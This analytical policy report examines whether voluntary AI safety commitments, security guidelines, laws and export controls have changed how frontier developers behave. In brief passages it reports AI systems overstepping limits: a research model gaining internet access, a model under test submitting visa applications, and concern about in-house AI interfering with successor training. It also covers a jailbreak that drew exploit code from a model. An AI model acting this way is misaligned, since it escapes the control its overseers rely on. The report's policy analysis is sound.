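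The reviewers most sharply criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. All four were among the six companies with thresholds and both kinds of halting conditions in METR's 2025 review. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all graded every area. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute could not grade how well companies protect their model weights,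 because they disclose too little about it.

Five companies filled in the institute's survey, which asked about practices they had not made public. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The institute lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still putting theirs into practice two years after the Seoul summit.

### The Hiroshima reports

Organisations that take part in the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework answer a questionnaire on seven topics, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their full answers. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first reports, from 20 organisations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google submitted reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are based outside the G7, did not either.

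The reports are hard to compare because the organisations came from many sectors and countries, and a company that trains models faces different risks from one that only uses them. Nobody checks the answers, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the system "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, addresses part of this problem. It has separate questions for model developers, application builders and users, covers AI agents, and is simpler so that small firms can take part. It does not add outside verification. More than 50 organisations pledged to report under it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and, this time, Mistral, but Meta and xAI were again missing. The list also includes a school and the Paris transport operator, so the framework is becoming less specifically a check on frontier developers.

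Companies that decide for themselves what to report tend to choose familiar topics. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Reporting may still be useful later. Saeri and colleagues compare it to climate disclosure, which began with inconsistent voluntary reports, then moved to a common format and later to legal duties. A study they cite found that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the law required them to report. Before that requirement, voluntary reports had mainly helped regulators learn what to ask for.

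### Other reasons for good conduct

Even where companies behave well, the commitments may not be the reason. The best example of safety frameworks affecting practice as intended comes from *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons, and all three reported adding stronger safeguards, including tighter security and real-time monitoring. But these are the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul, so their own earlier policies explain the safeguards at least as well as the promise to governments does.

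Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on AI safety, is another possible explanation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The Forum publishes advice on putting frameworks into practice, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities.

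The six members were also among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, which makes it hard to separate the Forum's influence from an early willingness to sign. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37 per cent, so signing early was not enough to ensure a high score. But one company is weak evidence, and the members are mostly large or well-funded firms with more staff to write and publish documents. The Forum may do more to attract companies that already take safety seriously than to change how they behave.

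Companies also react to events. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The September pause was expensive, but its immediate cause was an incident inside the company.

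Having a framework may have made it easier to pause, since staff had already discussed when they should. The pauses also came more than a year after OpenAI loosened its framework, so a company can be stricter or laxer in practice than its framework requires.

### Why companies loosened their promises

The explanations the companies gave are mostly about competitors. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it wanted commitments it could realistically keep on its own, and that the whole industry would have to deal with the largest risks together. Under its new policy, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. Google DeepMind may now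 consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

Other reasons had less to do with rivals. Microsoft said it had changed its review schedule to match its legal obligations. The EU's code for general-purpose AI calls for a review at least every twelve months, so the law became a reason for Microsoft to review less often than it had been doing voluntarily. Naver wanted to replace a single measure of performance with criteria based on how people use a system and what effects it has.

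The argument about competitors is serious. If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses customers and influence. In the adoption condition, c, the cost of following the guidance, therefore rises whenever a rival ignores it. Companies that adopted frameworks when the dangerous thresholds still seemed far away gave up little at the time, but c rose as their models approached those thresholds.

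If every company may lower its safety standards when a competitor has done so, one careless developer is enough to release all the others from their commitments. Four leading companies loosened their safety frameworks between April 2025 and April 2026, so customers who disapproved had few stricter companies to turn to. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks made no exception for what competitors do. A company can argue that the text allowed its approach to evolve, but a promise that lapses when a rival breaks it is much weaker than the one the governments announced.

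Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

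## Have joint AI security guidelines changed how developers protect their models?

There is little sign that the joint texts on AI security that governments have issued since 2023 changed how the leading developers protect their model weights. When developers say how much protection a model needs, the outside source they name, if any, is a report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Yet security guidance should be easier to follow than a promise to pause, because the fear of rivals that led companies to weaken those promises also gives them a reason to guard weights that a rival could steal.

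### What the 2023 Guidelines contain

NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* divides its advice into four stages:

- **Design:** teach staff about threats, work out who might attack the system and how, and weigh security when choosing a model.
- **Development:** check suppliers, keep track of models and data, and document them.
- **Deployment:** protect the infrastructure and the model, prepare for incidents, and release a system only after security tests.
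- **Operation:** monitor the system and its inputs, update it safely, and share lessons with others.

The agencies warn that attackers may steal model weights. Their main remedies are "implementing standard cyber security best practices" and controlling the interface through which users query the model. It is hard to say what evidence would prove that a company follows standard practice. Suppose one company lets 20 people access its weights and another lets 500. Both could tell an auditor that they follow standard practice, because the guidelines set no numerical limit on access.

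One of the more precise recommendations is for providers to compute and share a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each model file as soon as they have trained the model. An outsider could check whether a provider does this, but a hash only helps customers notice tampering and doesn't prevent theft.

The agencies wrote mainly for providers that use models hosted by another organisation or reach them through an external interface. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot this way may never hold the model's weights. But frontier developers helped to write the advice, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among the 17 outside contributors. The agencies kept the advice close to existing software security guidance, so these companies were probably already doing much of it.

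### From guidelines to a European standard

In April 2024, agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand expanded on the deployment and operation stages in NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Their advice on protecting weights was much more specific, and an auditor could check whether each measure was in place. They recommended that organisations keep encryption keys in a dedicated hardware device, require two people to act together to access the weights, and store the weights in a separate, highly restricted zone.

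But the agencies addressed this advice to organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. The NSA intended it for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems (NSA, 2024). Frontier developers, which hold the most valuable model weights, could still copy the controls, but they were not part of the stated audience.

Britain instead developed the 2023 text into a voluntary code. Its technology ministry, DSIT, consulted on the code in the summer of 2024 and received 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Many respondents wanted help putting the code into practice, so the ministry commissioned an implementation guide and published it with DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The code adds a fifth stage, the secure end of a system's life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security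 code of practice and implementation guide* (2025).

The ministry then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it into a technical specification and later a full European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reports that the standard was released in December 2025 and that Britain will revise its own code to match.

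*Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, an account by Hall, an official at the ministry, describes the requirements as testable. Companies can cite them in contracts with suppliers, and assessors may eventually check firms against them. In the adoption condition, this could raise p, the chance that someone notices a departure, which the 2023 text barely affected. But the standard is only a baseline for AI systems in general, and it is too new to have much of a record.

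The latest joint guidance covers agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. A&O Shearman's *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises this guidance, which the same five countries' agencies published on 1 May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and allow more autonomy as their security controls mature.

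Leading developers are less cautious in their own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses the danger that AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies could interfere with the training of their successors. Such work is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. These developers may have good controls, but the example suggests that advice to hold back has little influence when following it would slow a company's research.

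### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, starts from the attacker. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and for each group they listed the measures that would probably stop it. Security level 1 (SL1) is enough only against amateurs. Each higher level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

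| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
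| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

Measures like the hardware limit are much easier to check than "best practices". If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a device lets at most 100 kilobytes a second leave the system that holds them, a thief would need ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to copy the whole model. An inspector can check this protection by measuring the rate and doing the same calculation.

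Checking the measures does not prove that they would work. The 32 experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each level above. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some considered the limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

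Government agencies seem to have used RAND's work too. The 2024 joint guidance explains the value of weights in wording very close to RAND's, and RAND had published an interim version of its report in 2023. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same method to research know-how, which is harder to protect because someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

### What developers have adopted

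Measuring the guidelines' effect directly would require records of how each developer protected its weights before November 2023, which companies keep private. Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, wrote for the NCSC that the agencies would review the guidelines regularly and welcomed feedback on how organisations had implemented them. Hall later traced the guidelines through successive documents but gave no figures on how many companies followed them or what they changed. DSIT has published surveys on AI security, but a survey of current practice cannot by itself separate the guidelines' effect from other influences.

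What companies publish about themselves is the next best evidence, and it is sparse. A year after the guidelines appeared, the companies in the White House study by Wang and colleagues scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting model weights.

METR found that 11 of the 12 safety frameworks cover the security of model weights. None of the passages it quotes on this subject mentions the 2023 Guidelines. A citation would fit most naturally there, but METR quotes only extracts, so a company may cite the guidelines elsewhere.

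Some developers' policies do cite RAND's security recommendations. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, hacking or harmful manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. Magic, a smaller developer, based its planned measures on RAND's recommendations. Microsoft does not name RAND in the passages METR quotes, but its standard for high-risk models, protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", almost matches RAND's definition of SL3.

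Anthropic's plans allow a closer comparison. In October 2024 the company described the controls it meant to have for its next tier of security, called ASL-3, and Anthropic (2026) still shows the list on its policy page:

| Subject | 2023 Guidelines | RAND's SL3 (2024) | Anthropic's plan (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | "Appropriate" controls | Approval by several people; no direct access | Approval by several people; research tools without direct access |
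| Decoys to catch intruders | Not covered | Yes | Yes, including fake model weights |
| Searches of premises | Not covered | Routine searches for intruders and unauthorised devices | Regular searches for intruders and surveillance devices |
| Insider threat programme | Not covered | Yes | Yes |

The plan is much closer to RAND's list than to the guidelines, but this does not prove that Anthropic followed RAND. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place, and RAND, in its report, thanked Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, for his contributions. RAND's list may partly reflect what the most careful companies were already doing or intended to do.

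RAND also had the advantage of writing for frontier developers, while the agencies wrote mainly for the much larger number of firms that build on other companies' models. The guidelines may have taught those firms something new without affecting the frontier companies' policies. Still, the guidelines did not become the yardstick for frontier security despite endorsement by 18 countries, while at least three developers use the graded levels in RAND's report as one without any such endorsement.

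Even these developers use the levels loosely. Google DeepMind treats them as goals and expects the specific measures to change, which removes much of what an auditor could check. No outside body certifies companies against RAND's levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3, and stressed that companies do not publish this information. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3.

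Certificates are easier to verify, but they cover how a company manages AI more than how secure its models are. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was published in December 2023. Auditors check that a company has policies, clear responsibilities and a process for assessing the risks of its AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. This shows that an outsider examined the company's management of AI, but not whether criminals or spies could steal its model weights. It is also poor evidence that the guidelines had an effect, because the standard was published only weeks after them and its drafters had begun work long before.

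### Other reasons to guard a model

Companies have long protected valuable secrets without government advice. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights gets the result without paying for the training. In the adoption condition, the company's own benefit from security, b, may therefore cover the cost of the lower security levels even without a guideline.

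Attacks also give developers a reason to protect their models. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two. One, of a Meta model, came in March 2023, before the guidelines. The newsletter on the security gap mentions reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that outsiders reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Such incidents probably do more than general guidance to help security teams get money and staff, although it is hard to trace particular safeguards to them from outside.

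Customers can also make demands of developers. The 2024 joint guidance advises organisations to consider security when they write contracts for AI products, and to require the system's main developer to describe the likely threats. Anthropic lists contractual commitments among the obligations its security reviews should check. Guidance written for customers may therefore reach developers indirectly, through buyers who can choose another supplier. Insurers seem to play a much smaller part than they do for American nuclear plants. None of the passages on model weight security that METR quotes mentions insurers.

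These reasons are not equally strong at every level of security. Stricter security slows research, because fewer people can reach the weights and every transfer takes longer. The developer also bears only part of the harm from a theft. If criminals used a stolen model to build a weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. A developer acting only in its own interest will therefore protect its models less than the public needs.

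### The levels that no company will adopt alone

The two largest developers that refer to RAND's levels have both made SL4 depend on other developers. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate its research but emphasises that the whole frontier AI field must take this on. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Its own plans include ambitious research projects on security.

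The case for adopting SL4 only if competitors do is weaker than the case for pausing only if they do. A spy who cannot steal one company's weights may steal similar ones from a careless competitor, so the careful company pays the full cost of its security while the public gets only part of the benefit. But strong protection still keeps at least one copy of a dangerous capability from thieves, and it also protects the company's lead.

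RAND's security levels do make it easier to see when a developer weakens its commitments. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Readers could notice the change because the policy names the attackers it covers, whereas a company that promised only to follow best practice could have made the same change without revising its policy.

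Security staff at some developers are helping to work out what the highest level would require. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft credits contributions from OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though this does not mean that they or their companies endorse it. Under the draft, developers would keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, hold the weights in separate enclaves inside it, and physically limit how fast data could leave each enclave.

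The group wants companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. Secure buildings and specially designed chips take years to produce, so a company that waits for its competitors to commit may not have them in time to protect its models.

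## What changes when AI guidance is backed by law, contracts or chip exports?

Developers may adopt the most costly safeguards only if something makes their competitors do the same. Governments have begun to use laws, contracts and export controls to make that happen. The new laws require developers to publish and explain their safety policies, but several developers have continued to weaken theirs. Control over market access has worked much faster. In June 2026, a US export order took two Anthropic models offline the same day, although it did not enforce any published guidance.

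### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives makers of general-purpose AI models a few broad duties, such as documenting their models and having a policy on copyright. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its maker must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers.

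The Act says little about how to do this, so independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. As Zhu notes, signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Such frameworks began as company policies in 2023, spread through the Seoul commitments, and are now a way to show compliance with EU law.

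Signing the Code is voluntary, but until formal European standards exist, a company can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The AI Office then checks the company mainly against the Code, and the Commission can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties, but must find another way to prove that it meets them and can expect more questions.

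Most leading Western developers signed the Code. The first list, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral had promised a framework in Seoul but still had none in mid-2026. By signing the Code it made a similar promise, and this time a regulator is entitled to ask for the document.

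The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the AI Office will use them.

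### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they take national and international standards and industry best practice into account. The law therefore gives voluntary guidance a legal role, but each company decides which texts to use and how.

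A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties if a developer doesn't follow its own framework, whereas before 2026 a company that ignored its published policy mostly risked embarrassment.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

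| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

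The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping a test that its framework promises, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. A fine of $1 million adds only $0.5 million to the expected loss in the adoption condition, so the developer would still skip the test unless it feared for its reputation or expected many separate violations. Under the EU maximum, even a 1 per cent chance of losing €600 million would outweigh the saving.

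The state laws may not last in their present form. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has tried to override state AI rules but has not agreed on federal rules to replace them.

### What companies changed because of the laws

The clearest response is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its older safety policy and went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to list and justify its changes within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this promise follows the wording of California's law almost exactly, and the first version came out just before the law took effect. The timing and the text suggest that Anthropic wrote the framework because of the law.

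But the document also shows that readers may gain little, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them. Readers can see its list of changes but cannot check it against the old texts.

xAI is a harder case. It revised its framework in June 2026, five months after California's law took effect, and Zhu found no public account of the changes. The law does not define "material modification", and xAI may have given its reasons somewhere that Zhu did not look. If it didn't, it seems to have missed the thirty-day deadline.

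The laws have not stopped companies from loosening their promises. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta did so between February and April 2026, when California's law and the EU duties already applied. California lets a company weaken its framework as long as it explains why. Zhu argues that an explanation is the wrong thing to require, because readers learn why a framework changed but not what changed. Apart from marked-up copies, no form of account in Zhu's sample identified more than half of the material changes. A duty to list every change would add little work for companies, since they already know what they edited.

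Penalising a company for breaking its own framework may also encourage it to promise less, because each specific promise is another way to break the law. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. The companies that loosened their frameworks mostly cited competition, and some had begun before the law took effect. But a legal minimum can lead a stricter company to lower its standards, as Microsoft's less frequent reviews suggest.

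### Government contracts

Governments can also write guidance into their purchasing contracts. Since the end of 2017, the US Defense Department has required contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, the US standards agency. For years, contractors mostly assessed themselves. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not applying the requirements consistently. In November 2025 the department began to phase in a certification scheme that will require outside assessors to check many contractors.

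This is much like the record of the older regimes. A contract clause made the text binding, but the department still had to add inspections after finding that firms had not done what they had agreed to. The clause also protects only the government's information, so a developer could comply with it while guarding its unreleased models badly. The 2024 joint guidance on deploying AI securely was partly intended for defence contractors, so a government could turn the guidance's advice on model weights into a contract term in the same way.

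A large customer can push a developer to drop its own safeguards as well as to tighten them. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department did so after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The threat was serious because the company relied heavily on federal contracts.

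### Licences for AI chips

The most advanced AI chips are mostly American designs, so the US government can set security terms for foreign data centres that want to buy them. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a scheme that lets approved data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators must describe their security and their customers, and let US officials inspect the site. The inspection requirement goes further than American nuclear supply agreements, which gave the United States no right to check how its material was protected.

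A much broader rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited how many chips most countries could buy and set security requirements for large data centres. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It has since preferred to negotiate with individual countries and buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department is responsible for checking compliance.

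US law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so it is hard to know how often the United States has refused one over security. The best evidence that chip access changes behaviour comes from G42. Under American pressure, it began to phase out Chinese hardware in 2023, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the next year. Without that pressure, G42 presumably would not have replaced working equipment.

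G42 also published a safety framework in February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, as the Seoul commitments required. It wanted American chips, which gave it a reason to look trustworthy, but this may not have influenced its decision to publish.

The licence terms are mainly meant to keep chips, and remote access to them, away from China. A data centre could meet them while renting its computers to a developer with no safety framework. Governments could add conditions on how customers test their models or protect the weights, but American officials would then have to assess those practices as well as check that the chips were still in place.

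### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest use of market access so far has been to restrict AI models themselves. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the government restricted two models under export controls ten days after the order.

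On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm calls it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

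The department did not order Anthropic to shut the models down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

The government cited national security as its reason. According to Bove, officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details.

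Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account is specific enough for others to test.

Anthropic changed its product within eighteen days. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government:

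- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.

On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments in a letter and warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke them.

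The new filter is good evidence of behaviour change because it came days after the order, targeted the technique in the report and made the product worse for some customers. The other promises are weaker evidence, since Anthropic had already been working with US officials on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

The order also seems to have affected a competitor, OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. The request probably carried more weight because the government had just restricted another company's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not ideal.

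Yet the order is a poor model for enforcing guidance, because it wasn't tied to any. No published text specified how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

The standard came afterwards. Anthropic began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

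- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

With a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks, a government could say in advance which scores would lead to restrictions. Two companies might still score the same jailbreak differently, but they would be arguing about the same questions.

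Using market access as leverage can also weaken that leverage. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off the models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The United States lost influence over research reactors when fewer of them needed its highly enriched uranium. It could similarly lose influence over AI users if they turn to suppliers in other countries.

### The Joint Commitment

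By September 2026, several developers were calling for a slower pace, and the White House responded with another voluntary text. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is an agreement with one government, so it is not multilateral guidance, but it promises more outside checking than the Seoul text does.

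Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers. Each company will:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
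4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The government announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball. He left the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about their practices, off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

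A company that breaks the agreement could still be sued on other grounds. OpenAI is facing a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite California's new law to argue that it is no defence that the incident was autonomous.

The original text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

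| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the independent board committee |

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is good. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing the results. The auditors will assess whether each company's controls work "as intended", so weak controls could pass if they do what they were intended to do. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditors will check.

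The Basel reviewers assess every country against the same text and publish a grade, whereas the Joint Commitment's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Their reports could still matter if directors are willing to stop a project. But the Joint Commitment has no equivalent of INPO's insurer, which could penalise a company for a bad result.

The government's ability to check is also uncertain. The Commerce Department has a centre that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had the centre's staff report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers could doubt that the centre judges all companies equally, and the public could distrust a favourable result.

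The task force has mostly reacted to incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force's first "action" came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. In October it told companies to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning carries no penalty, so it relies on companies remembering what happened to Anthropic in June.

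### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of voluntary rules point first to speed. Six companies and the White House agreed to the Joint Commitment in September 2026 and had a timetable by December. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until August 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the commitment as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open.

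Laws can also require a method before anyone knows whether it works. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI "obsolete". The EU and California both decide which models need the most care by how much computation their training used. That measure could become misleading if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation. The industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks in mid-2026, so a law passed a year earlier could not have referred to one.

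Binding rules may favour large companies too. A $5 million audit would cost 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. Some of the strongest calls for binding rules come from large companies. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to run mandatory tests on the most advanced models before release. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. These companies may be sincere, but they may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

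The worry about small firms is the easiest to address. California's main duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and Microsoft wants mandatory testing only for models at what it calls the true frontier. A start-up that trains a modest model would be subject to neither.

The argument that methods are immature is stronger, but it mainly counts against writing technical details into statutes. A law can impose a general duty and leave the details to a text that experts revise, as the EU does with its Code. The speed of voluntary guidance also matters less than it seems, because companies can sign a text quickly without committing to act quickly. The Joint Commitment still had no date for completing an audit after the December meeting.

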